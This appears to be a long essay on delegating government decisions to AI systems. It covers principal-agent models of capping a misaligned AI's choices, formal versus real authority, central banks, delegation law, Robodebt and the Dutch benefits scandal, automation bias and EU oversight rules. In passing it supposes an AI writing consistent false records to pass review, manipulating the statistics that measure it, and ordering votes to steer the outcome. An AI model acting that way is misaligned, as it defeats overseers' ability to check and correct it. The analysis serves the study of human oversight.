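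Parliament can do better by capping the AI's spending at 1 − b, which is 0.8 here. When the right level is below 0.6, the cap makes no difference and the AI still overspends by 0.2. Above 0.6, the AI would spend more than 0.8 without the cap, so it spends exactly 0.8. That is the middle of the range from 0.6 to 1, and it is what parliament would have chosen if it had known only that the right level was above 0.6. The average loss falls to b² − (4/3)b³, or 0.029.

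Holmström proved that no other limit on the agent's choices does better than a cap in this setting, as Ball and Gao (2023) recount in *Benefiting from Bias*. The more biased the agent, the lower the best cap. At a bias of 0.5, the best cap is 0.5, which parliament would have chosen on its own, so it gains nothing by delegating.

Biases can also add up along the chain. If a ministry overspends by 0.1 and its AI system adds another 0.1, the loss without a cap rises from 0.01 to 0.04. An AI system biased by 0.1 toward underspending would cancel the ministry's bias.

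#### When nobody knows how aligned the agent is

Now suppose parliament doesn't know the AI's bias, only that it is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5. Full delegation loses 0.0025 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, an average of 0.126, so parliament would do better to keep the decision. If the AI were known to have the average bias, 0.275, full delegation would lose only 0.076, which is slightly better than deciding alone. Uncertainty about the bias makes delegation worse because the loss grows with the square of the bias.

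A cap changes the answer again. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) studies principals that don't know their agent's bias, such as a legislature that is unsure how ideological a committee is. Applied to the example above, Tanner's formula gives a best cap of about 0.64 and an average loss of about 0.055.

| Average loss | Bias 0.05 | Bias 0.2 | Bias 0.5 | Bias 0.05 or 0.5, equally likely |
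|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Full delegation | 0.0025 | 0.040 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Delegation with the best cap | 0.0023 | 0.029 | 0.083 | 0.055 |

Uncertainty about alignment is therefore a strong argument against unlimited delegation but a much weaker one against limited delegation. A reliable test of alignment would still be valuable, because parliament's average loss would fall from 0.055 to 0.043 if it could learn the bias before setting the cap.

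Parliament could let the AI choose between different sets of limits and infer its bias from the choice. Tanner shows that this can help only when losses rise less steeply than the square of the distance from the ideal decision. The principal then offers one set with extreme options but no moderate ones, and the less biased agent chooses it. With steeper losses, including squared ones, offering a choice never helps, because any set that would attract only the less biased agent harms the principal more than the information helps.

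*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if the agent's values are nearly identical to the principal's. It can still be rational to delegate particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned agent if the agent is sufficiently more knowledgeable or capable than the principal. Someone could therefore consistently accept AI control of flood spending and reject an AI-run government.

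#### When more knowledge makes things worse

*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) shows that when two agents have the same bias, the principal can do better with the one who knows less, for a range of intermediate biases. Suppose a cruder AI can tell only whether the right level of flood spending is in the lower or the upper half of the scale, and parliament lets it choose only 0.25 or 0.75. With a bias of 0.2, it would prefer to spend 0.45 when the need is low. Since 0.45 is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, it picks 0.25, as parliament would want. It also picks the option parliament would want when the need is high. The average loss is about 0.021, compared with 0.029 for the fully informed AI with a spending cap.

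Given the same two options, the better-informed AI would choose 0.75 whenever the right level was above 0.3. A more capable system can therefore serve the public worse than a less capable one, even if it is no more misaligned, because it can find every case in which a small push suits it.

These results depend on the details of the model. *Random Cap* (2026) gives an example in which a different distribution of needs makes a set of options with a gap in the middle strictly better than any cap. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) also finds gaps useful. Its agent can leave things as they are or make a substantial change, but not the small changes that would always tempt a biased agent.

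The biggest simplification is that the misaligned AI wants a bit too much of one thing, which parliament can measure and cap. A finance ministry can refuse to pay more than 0.8. It would be much harder to cap how misleading a report is, or how far an AI's foreign policy departs from what voters would want if they understood it.

### Formal and real authority

In Holmström's model, parliament can always enforce the cap, but in practice the person with the right to decide often follows someone else's advice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They observe that a country's president controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions, although the president may have the right to make many more.

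In one model of delegation, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects are good. Some projects are so bad that neither would pick a project at random. If the principal learns which project is best for her, she picks it, whatever the agent recommends. If she doesn't learn this, she approves the agent's proposal, because his favourite project is better for her than doing nothing. The agent then has real authority, even though she could have overruled him.

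Suppose an AI system always has a proposal ready, and its favourite project is worth 80% as much to the minister as the best one. If she can work out the best project half the time, she gets 90% of the possible value on average. If she loses the time or knowledge to do this, her legal powers stay the same, but she signs everything and gets 80%. If the AI's favourite project were worth only 20% as much to her as the best one, losing the ability to check would cut her average from 60% to 20%, and she would still sign, because 20% is better than nothing.

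A principal who can no longer check advice keeps formal authority but loses real authority. Signing is her best option given what she knows, so it doesn't mean she is lazy or cowardly. Aghion and Tirole find that agents gain real authority when their superior is overloaded, when decisions are urgent, and when several superiors have to agree before they can intervene. AI makes overload and urgency more likely, since a system can produce proposals much faster than a minister can read them.

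Aghion and Tirole consider an agent who can act without prior approval, while the principal can stop the project later at a cost. The principal will do so only if letting the project continue would cost her more. A minister with a veto over an AI's decisions would therefore let many mistakes stand, even if she noticed all of them.

A boss who leaves a human official alone loses some control but encourages her to do better work, because an official who expects to be overruled has little reason to investigate carefully. This benefit matters much less with an AI system, which doesn't need an incentive to work hard. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to an organisation that employs both, and find that the problem becomes motivating the human. In a simple version, if an AI finds the best option 90% of the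 time and has the final say, the official works only hard enough to find a good option 10% of the time. If the official has the final say, and the AI's choice would benefit her half as much as her own, she works hard enough to find one 55% of the time.

Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may do better with a less reliable AI, because people tend to "fall asleep at the wheel" when the AI is very reliable. Their model assumes that the AI chooses what is best for the organisation when it knows what that is, and that only the human has other aims. If the AI might be misaligned, an attentive human matters even more, because she guards against the AI's aims as well as its mistakes.

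Aghion and Tirole note that a principal who knows nothing can still use her formal authority by refusing to sign until the agent has ruled out the disastrous options, provided he can supply evidence that she is able to verify. A minister who could not design a dam may still be able to follow a demonstration that a particular design will not burst. This works better in engineering than in diplomacy, where an adviser can rarely prove that a proposal will not lead to war.

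### Central banks and Tucker's conditions

Democracies already give much power to unelected experts, and central banks are the most developed example. A central bank usually chooses how to pursue a goal that it does not set. In Britain, the Treasury sets an inflation target of 2%, and a committee of the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter to the Chancellor. When inflation passed 11% in October 2022, anyone could see that the bank had missed its target. The law also lets the Treasury overrule the bank on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances.

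Some central banks fit this pattern less well. The European Union's treaties require the European Central Bank to keep prices stable, but the bank itself defined stable prices as 2% inflation. Even with a fixed target, the choice of interest rate affects how borrowers fare compared with savers, so control over means is never entirely separate from decisions about who gains.

Expertise is only part of the reason for making central banks independent, since politicians could ask the bank for advice and still set interest rates themselves. But politicians have a reason to cut rates before an election, and if businesses and unions expect this, prices rise without any lasting benefit to the economy. Delegating the decision lets politicians make a believable promise to keep inflation low. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a government may even gain by appointing a central banker who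 dislikes inflation more than society does, which would mean that a biased agent can serve its principal better than an unbiased one.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for this kind of delegation in *Unelected Power* (2018). He argues that a legislature should delegate only if, among other conditions, society has settled what it wants, the legislature can state a goal clear enough to monitor, and politicians would struggle to keep their own promises to pursue that goal. The agency must have tools that work, and it should not make major choices about values or how to distribute wealth. He also wants the agency to publish the principles it will follow, and the legislature to say in advance what happens in an emergency.

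An AI system could in principle meet these conditions for setting interest rates, but not for most of what governments do. Nobody has a numerical target for a good asylum policy, and a national budget consists largely of choices about distribution. Tucker's emphasis on promises also suggests that supporters of a handover would have to show that politicians would predictably fail to follow an AI's advice when they should, because a government can benefit from the AI's knowledge just by asking for advice.

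### American law on delegation

The United States Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and courts have inferred that Congress may not simply give it away. Since *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), a law that delegates power to an agency has had to contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for breaking this rule only in 1935, so the constraint is weak in practice. More recently, the court has also required Congress to say clearly when it wants an agency to decide a "major question", as in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about regulating power stations.

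The Supreme Court applied the intelligible principle test again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect enough money from telecoms companies to subsidise services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, without saying how much. The court upheld the law by six votes to three, holding that an instruction to raise what is "sufficient" for a defined purpose sets both a minimum and a maximum on what the agency can collect.

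The case also tested the rule on delegating power to private parties, which matters more for AI because companies supply most of it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the court rejected a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it accepted a scheme in which producers only proposed prices and a public commission could approve or change them. The telecoms commission relied on a private non-profit company to forecast how much money the fund would need. The court found this lawful because the company only advised the commission, which made the decisions itself.

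However, the commission's own rules let the forecasts take effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days, so the arrangement is on the veto rung of the ladder. The lower court had complained that the commission's approval was little more than a formality. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Supreme Court was satisfied that the commission had formal authority and did not require proof of real authority. A government using an AI system could probably meet the same standard even if officials hardly ever changed the system's recommendations.

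In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr concluded that American agencies could use machine learning under existing law if they did so with care. They argued that people building such a system must state mathematically what it should maximise, which gives it a more exact principle than most statutes contain. They also thought the rule on private delegates posed little difficulty, because it exists to stop them from using public power for their own benefit, and an algorithm has no interests of its own.

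This was a reasonable view of the systems they had in mind, which made predictions such as which factory was probably breaking safety rules. It is less convincing for a language model that must interpret written instructions. Training can leave such a model pursuing something other than what its makers intended, so stating the objective exactly does not determine what the model will do. The supplier also has interests, even if the software has none, and may be able to change the system's behaviour without asking the agency.

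Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, asks what people who delegate to AI could learn from the law on government agencies. He is concerned with the regulation of AI itself, but most of his points apply to other policies. Agencies know more than the legislatures that create them and the courts that review them, and they can drift from their purpose, yet the law has found ways to use them. Caputo would give an AI a specific task with clear guidance. He would require humans to decide very important questions, such as the military's use of autonomous AI, or to supervise those decisions closely.

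Caputo also recommends procedures that work when the overseer cannot judge the answer. American judges lack expertise in car safety, but in 1983 the Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to drop a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags because the agency had never explained why it did not simply require airbags. Under this "hard look" review, judges check whether an agency considered the evidence and gave reasons. Those reasons must be the ones it acted on, not ones it invented later. Agencies must also invite comments before making most rules, which brings in local knowledge. An AI system could follow all these steps. For example, Caputo suggests it could propose the level of risk at which a company must carry out a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal.

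An AI could satisfy these procedures without honouring their purpose more easily than a human agency could. An agency that wants to hide its motives has to get many people to write a false record, and some of them may keep the real memos or testify against it. A single AI system could write ten thousand consistent pages overnight. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to inspect a model's internal workings and the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which could reveal more about its motives than courts ever learn about an official's. Reason-giving is probably a weaker check on AI than on people for now, but it could become a stronger one if they succeed. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) also point out in *The Digital Gorilla* that the legal standards for delegation, reason-giving and judicial review are still tied to human officials.

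### Oversight across a wide gap in ability

A legislature can oversee a central bank because legislators and their staff can understand most of what the bank does. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government take this understanding for granted. He defines "cognitive comparability" as a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern, and asks what would happen if it disappeared.

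Rost imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution, with a limited task such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions can suspend or replace it, and they must renew its mandate periodically. He also assumes it is trying to do its job. Even so, he finds that the arrangement fails four of the six standards he applies. He thinks better institutions might solve two of these problems by keeping the AI within its limits and avoiding dependence on a single system. He thinks political theory has no answer yet to the other two. People could not assess the reasons for decisions made about them, and they would be subject to a power they could not effectively contest.

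His most useful argument is that checks on an agent can all fail together if they depend on the principal's ability to judge the agent's work. A central bank publishes its minutes, its governor testifies to the legislature, and politicians decide whether to reappoint her. Each check can make up for a weakness in another. If the minutes are obscure, legislators can question her, and if she evades their questions, they can choose somebody else. But if legislators couldn't judge how well the bank was doing, they wouldn't understand the minutes, see through the testimony or know whom to dismiss. Adding another committee wouldn't fix this, because it would depend on the same missing ability.

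Rost distinguishes this problem from secrecy. Disclosure would largely cure the opacity of COMPAS, the secret program that American courts have used. But overseers could not understand an AI whose reasoning no human could follow, even if they could read every step. He does not think they could safely rely on its record either, because they would struggle to work out what would have happened without it, and the AI might be able to influence the measures they used.

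Part of Rost's conclusion follows from his definitions. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is wide enough to damage the checks that work on existing institutions, so naturally those checks fail across a radical gap. It is harder to say how wide the gap must be, and the answer probably differs by subject. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A legislator who could never have designed an evacuation plan can confirm that its bridges exist and will bear the traffic. Overseers could also use other AI systems to examine the one in charge, though they would need some reason to trust those systems. Rost accepts that several systems checking one another would change parts of his analysis.

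Rost considers the objection that he has assumed his conclusion by taking his standards from democratic theory. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for central banks, courts and the European Commission. This shows that the standards do not condemn all unelected power, but it does not answer someone like Arneson, who never accepted those standards and would judge the AI by its results. Rost's better argument against Arneson is that somebody still has to be able to tell whether the results are good.

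### Where the comparison with agencies fails

A central bank knows more than parliament about monetary policy, but not about schools or defence. Economists at universities and private banks know about as much as it does and readily criticise it. An AI that ran a whole government might know more than parliament about every subject, including how members of parliament tend to react to bad news. The outside experts who would normally criticise it might rely on the same model for their analysis.

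The people who work in an agency also live in the country they help to govern. Central bankers have mortgages and children who will inherit the economy, and they can go to prison for fraud. Their staff can resign, leak documents or refuse an order they think is illegal, which makes it hard for an agency to do something outrageous in secret. Copies of one AI model wouldn't offer this protection, because they would all have the same training.

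Oversight also gets harder as the number of decisions grows. Courts and legislatures developed their methods for agencies that each make a limited number of major decisions a year, with months of argument over each. If an AI revised ten thousand rules every night, a court that took a hard look at one of them would learn little about the others.

The comparison works best for a narrow task with a result that outsiders can measure, which is why Tucker's conditions and Rost's suggestions for further work both point towards such tasks. Someone other than the agent must also do the measuring. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics, not the Bank of England, produces the inflation figures. A parliament that let an AI set interest rates would need to prevent the AI from controlling the statistics office as well, because it could then change the figures to meet any target.

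## What counts as human control of an AI's decisions

The legal right to overrule an AI system gives people control of a decision only if they could realistically have stopped or changed it. That depends on five conditions, which an auditor could test:

1. The person in charge understands the choice, including whom it will help or harm and what the main alternative is.
2. She has time to examine it.
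3. She has a real alternative, such as a second plan that somebody has already worked out.
4. She can refuse without paying a penalty for it.
5. Her refusal takes effect.

People can lose control of an AI's decisions if even one condition is unmet. For example, a benefits officer may notice that an AI has rejected a claim by mistake. If her manager lowers her performance rating whenever she goes against the system's recommendation, she will probably sign the rejection anyway.

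How often officials overrule the system is a hard measure to interpret. If they accept 99% of its recommendations, the system may be excellent or they may have stopped reading the cases. An auditor can test this by planting deliberate mistakes among the recommendations, much as airports project fake images of weapons onto baggage inspectors' screens. If officials catch most of the planted mistakes, they must understand the cases and have time to review them. The auditor could also check whether officials who often overrule the system get fewer promotions, and follow a sample of overruled recommendations to see whether the agency acted on the officials' decisions.

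### Five powers over an AI system

People can control an AI system by approving or vetoing its decisions, auditing them afterwards, hearing appeals from those affected, or changing its objective.

| Power | When people use it | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before a decision takes effect | Preventing harm | Officials may sign without reading |
| Veto | Once the AI has decided | Stopping obvious mistakes | A decision stands if nobody looks at it |
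| Audit | Weeks or years later | Finding patterns across many cases | It comes too late for people already harmed |
| Appeal | When someone affected complains | Correcting a single case | Many people never complain |
| Changing the objective | At any time | Changing all later decisions | The effects are hard to predict |

The five conditions apply to each of these powers. A claimant who has two weeks to appeal against a decision she can't understand has no more control than an official who signs decisions without reading them. The power to change the AI's objective matters most, because it affects every later decision. If a supplier can change the objective in a software update without asking the ministry, the ministry has weak control, even if its officials read every letter before it goes out.

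### A minister, a parliament and a president

Suppose a minister signs 500 AI decisions a day. She would have about 58 seconds for each if she spent eight hours on them, or about seven seconds if she spent one hour. She can refuse any of them, and her refusal would take effect, but she doesn't have time to find out which ones to refuse.

Ministers already put their names to far more than they read. British courts have accepted since the 1940s that civil servants may take decisions in a minister's name. This works fairly well because the civil servant who prepared the decision usually understood it and had time for it. If an AI prepares all 500 decisions, the minister's signature may be the only human contribution, and she would take the blame for any mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs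 the force of a crash. The minister would have more control if she stopped signing, read ten decisions a day properly, and spent the rest of the hour on the system's objective and on which cases should come to her.

A parliament voting on an AI-written budget may have months to debate it, but if its members can't cost it independently, they can't tell whether a new pension will cost 4 billion a year or 9 billion. They also have no real alternative, because they would need the same system to cost any amendment they wrote. They could reject the whole budget, but how much disruption that causes depends on the country. In the United States, agencies have to close if Congress doesn't fund them. In Spain, the previous year's budget continues automatically, so rejecting the new one is less disruptive.

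The US Congress relied heavily on the president's budget office for estimates until 1974, when it created the Congressional Budget Office to produce its own. A parliament given an AI-written budget would need a similar office, with its own staff, access to the underlying data and a different AI model. It could also ask several models for a budget. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) gives GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok the same instructions for dividing up social spending in Spain and Germany, so that any differences come mainly from the models. Members would know there was a choice to make wherever the models disagreed, but they could conclude less from agreement, because the models might share the same mistake.

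Members could also check some things about a budget without understanding how the AI wrote it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Algorithmic Governance* (Boehmer, 2024) gives an example from cities where residents vote on local projects. Some of these cities use a voting rule that gives minorities a fairer share of the money but is very hard to work through by hand. To show that the result is fair, the city can give each voter an equal amount of imaginary money and publish a list of how each one "spends" it on projects they support. Anyone can then check that the money pays for every winning project, and that the supporters of a losing project don't have enough left to pay for it. A check like this could show that a budget treats regions proportionally, but not that the AI had estimated the cost of a bridge correctly.

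A president who consults a chatbot seems to be in the strongest position of the three, because she can ignore its answer. The South Korean journalist Lee Jung-woo asked the computer scientist Joanna Bryson how anyone could tell whether such a president was still in control. Bryson replied in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026) that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use". She thinks powerful people need to be part of a network that holds them to account, whatever tools they use. She also wants leaders to say where their knowledge comes from. A chatbot may not have based its answer on the sources it cites, but people can still check whether those sources support it. For hard questions, Bryson tries several independent models, preferably from different countries, and she warns that leaders must also consider espionage.

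Bryson's advice would help a president catch a false claim about what the constitution says, but it would do less to protect her from subtler influence. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* cites a 2024 experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people who talked to a politically biased model moved towards its views, including in how they divided up public money. This happened whatever party they supported, and most did not notice. A president who is free to reject a chatbot's advice might therefore never want to. She could guard against this by writing down her own view before asking, and by keeping advisers who haven't seen the chatbot's answer.

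### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Two governments have done great harm with automated systems much simpler than today's AI. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency checked the income people reported each fortnight against their tax records. It divided their yearly income by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match what they had reported, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing.

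The scheme, known as Robodebt, affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The Independent links the policy to several suicides and puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts.

In July 2023, a royal commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online phase of Australia's Robodebt scheme (AIhub, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). The software could not depart from its rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister Albanese, *Final report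 of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

Officials weakened other controls too. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (March 2026) announced that the commission had found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. In 2015, one had intentionally misled officers of another department who were preparing a cabinet submission on the scheme. In 2017, the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Tribunal members began to rule against these debts in 2017, but the tribunal did not publish such rulings and the agency kept using the same method.

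The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly in the 2010s, and often demanded that they repay everything they had received, even for a small error in their paperwork. Many lost their homes or jobs. The parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month.

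From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to give applications a risk score, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the system gave them no information about why an application had scored highly. Without that information they could not review the applications usefully, and some already had reason to be suspicious of an application simply because it had reached them.

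In both scandals, the victims' main difficulty was finding anyone who could and would stop the process. They would have the same difficulty whenever a more capable system was wrong. This holds even if, as a supporter of AI government could say, both scandals came from people using crude software to enforce harsh policies. A modern language model would probably not have treated a yearly average as a reliable guide to a student's income in March, which is a good reason to use better software.

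### How officials respond to algorithmic advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises studies of pilots, doctors and soldiers, which found that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to think about.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants making a decision about teachers saw a prediction of how well each teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Among the 605 people in the first experiment, those who saw the algorithm's prediction were no more likely to follow it than the others.

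The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this pattern selective adherence. It is worrying for human oversight because officials with this bias would correct the system's mistakes about some groups but not others.

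The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, officials can learn to review algorithms more fairly, though perhaps only soon after a scandal.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They too were selective, trusting and following recommendations that matched their professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. Officers who rely on their own judgement might therefore protect the public from a faulty system, but they might also ignore a fair system when it contradicts their prejudices.

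These experiments gave people time to think and no reason to fear their managers. Evidence from real offices comes from Poland, where job centres began using a questionnaire and an algorithm in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups. A person's group determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Its researchers suggested that clerks lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed the algorithm was objective. If the first two explanations are right, the job centres did not meet the conditions on time and penalties.

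Language models may be harder to oversee than these older systems, because they give advice on many subjects in the same confident voice, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that users without specialist methods have few ways to check it. There is little experimental evidence yet on officials who use current models, and the nearest good evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose a set of cases with advice from ChatGPT. All of them had taken a course on using AI, but those who received advice with deliberate mistakes in half of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the one in this experiment, which also gives people less practice at spotting them.

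### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A government can still make such decisions if a law authorises them and protects people's rights and interests.

An agency might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an official sign each decision. European regulators say in their guidance that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who makes the final decision "draws strongly" on it.

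Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in welfare, policing, migration and the courts. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, reverse or stop what the system does. Under Article 26, an agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules cover most of the conditions for control, but neither article mentions how much time overseers should have or protects them from managers who dislike having the system overruled.

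Under the Act, Article 14 was originally due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Parliament and the member states have since backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes a 2024 US memorandum that directed federal agencies to offer human consideration and remedies to people affected by adverse AI decisions. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept requirements for human oversight and appeals for high-impact government uses of AI.

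Most of these rules protect individuals from decisions about their own cases. They would help the claimants whose letters the minister signs, but they do little for the parliament or the president. Article 22 does not apply to a national budget, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include writing a budget or advising a head of government.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these wrongly assume that people can oversee algorithms well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and cited evidence suggesting that people can't. He argues that such policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes faulty systems seem acceptable and lets agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility. He would make agencies show, before using an algorithm, that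 it suits the job and that any human oversight they propose works in practice. The public would then have to review and approve the plan.

Green's proposal is compatible with the conditions for control, since testing those conditions is one way to get the evidence he wants. But approval before a system starts work can't prevent every later problem, so agencies would still need ways to correct the system.

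### Reasons, appeals, reserved matters and random review

A duty to give reasons helps people see whether a decision was mistaken. Abiri recommends short letters in plain language for decisions with serious consequences, and published principles that state what a system is meant to do and what it will not do. Somebody then has to check that the reasons are true. If a letter gives low income as the reason for refusing a loan, an auditor can run the case again with a higher income. If the system still refuses, the letter was wrong or incomplete. The Court of Justice suggested a similar approach in 2025, when it said that a company could explain an automated credit decision by telling the applicant how far different data would have changed the result.

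An appeal gives the case to someone with a reason to look at it closely. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review wherever the government automates decisions, and a body with the power to audit the systems. It also recommended that the new tribunal publish important social security rulings, and that the agency tell its senior officials about cases that raise significant legal questions. Abiri similarly argues that a remedy should correct the rule as well as the outcome. Otherwise an agency can keep losing appeals and still repeat the mistake in every case where nobody appeals. The Australian government accepted the commission's recommendations at least in principle, but it promised only to consider a legal framework for automation and an audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

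A legislature can also reserve some decisions for people. German administrative law allows a fully automated decision only if a statute permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. Other countries could reserve decisions to go to war, change the constitution or send someone to prison. Reserving a decision guarantees that a person makes it, but that person could still sign whatever an AI recommends, so the conditions for control matter here too. A legislature could get round the German rule by writing a law that leaves no discretion, though decisions made without discretion can still be unlawful, as those made by Robodebt's formula were.

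Random independent review is the best way to check the minister's 500 daily decisions. If 5% of them are bad and she reads ten a day, chosen at random, she has a 40% chance of seeing at least one bad decision on the first day and a 92% chance within a five-day working week. She would soon learn that something was wrong, provided she could recognise a bad decision. But if only one of a day's 500 decisions is disastrous, she has a 2% chance of reading it. Random review is therefore good at finding common faults, while reserved matters are more useful for rare decisions with very serious consequences.

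### When human review makes decisions worse

If an AI makes better decisions than officials do, letting officials overrule it may do more harm than good. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. An official reviews every decision and corrects 30 of the mistakes, but she also overturns 38 (4%) of the 950 correct decisions. There are now 58 wrong decisions instead of 50, even though she caught most of the AI's mistakes. The better the AI gets, the harder it is for her to improve the results. If it made only 10 mistakes and she corrected six, overturning just seven of the 990 correct decisions would make the results worse.

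Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it didn't have.

This is a strong argument against having officials review every case, but a much weaker one against appeals, because people who appeal are more likely to have a good case. If 100 people appealed and 30 of them were right, the same official would correct 18 mistakes and wrongly overturn about three good decisions. An agency could also plant mistakes to find out which officials review well, and let only those officials overrule the system.

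Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally bad. A wrongly paid benefit costs the state money, but a wrongly cancelled one can make a family lose its home, so it may be worth accepting more mistakes of the first kind to avoid a few of the second. An agency could let officials overrule the AI only in the claimant's favour. A fault in one AI system can also affect every claimant in the country at once, far more people than one official's mistakes could harm. It may be worth losing some accuracy in normal times to have people who can notice such a fault.

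The bail study could score the judges because a defendant either appears in court or doesn't. Nobody can score a parliament this way when it rejects an AI's plan to close small rural hospitals, because its members may simply give more weight to short journeys to hospital than the AI did.

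## Why an AI cannot simply do what the people want

Even a perfectly obedient AI, with no aims of its own that could differ from parliament's, would face conflicting views about what matters, because members of the public disagree with each other. When some of them want a hospital and others want lower taxes, an AI ordered to do what the people want needs a rule for combining their wishes, and reasonable rules can give different answers.

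Economists and philosophers study these rules in a field called social choice theory. Their results hold whether a returning officer, a parliament or an AI applies the rules.

### A vote that goes round in circles

Suppose a government has some spare money, and 100 voters rank three ways to use it:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Health spending | Tax cuts | Debt reduction |
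| 33 | Tax cuts | Debt reduction | Health spending |
| 32 | Debt reduction | Health spending | Tax cuts |

Suppose 100 voters rank three uses of public money. They prefer health spending to tax cuts by 67 to 33, tax cuts to debt reduction by 68 to 32, and debt reduction to health spending by 65 to 35. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever option the AI chooses, about two thirds of the voters would prefer one of the other options. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

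An AI that followed majority votes would have to hold them in some order, and the order can decide the result. Suppose most voters prefer health spending to tax cuts, most prefer tax cuts to debt reduction, and most prefer debt reduction to health spending. If the AI holds a vote between two of these options and then puts the winner up against the third, the third always wins. For example, health spending beats tax cuts but then loses to debt reduction. Whoever orders the votes therefore picks the winner. A committee chair sometimes has this power too, but has to guess how people will vote. An AI that knew everyone's rankings could produce any of the three results while counting every vote honestly.

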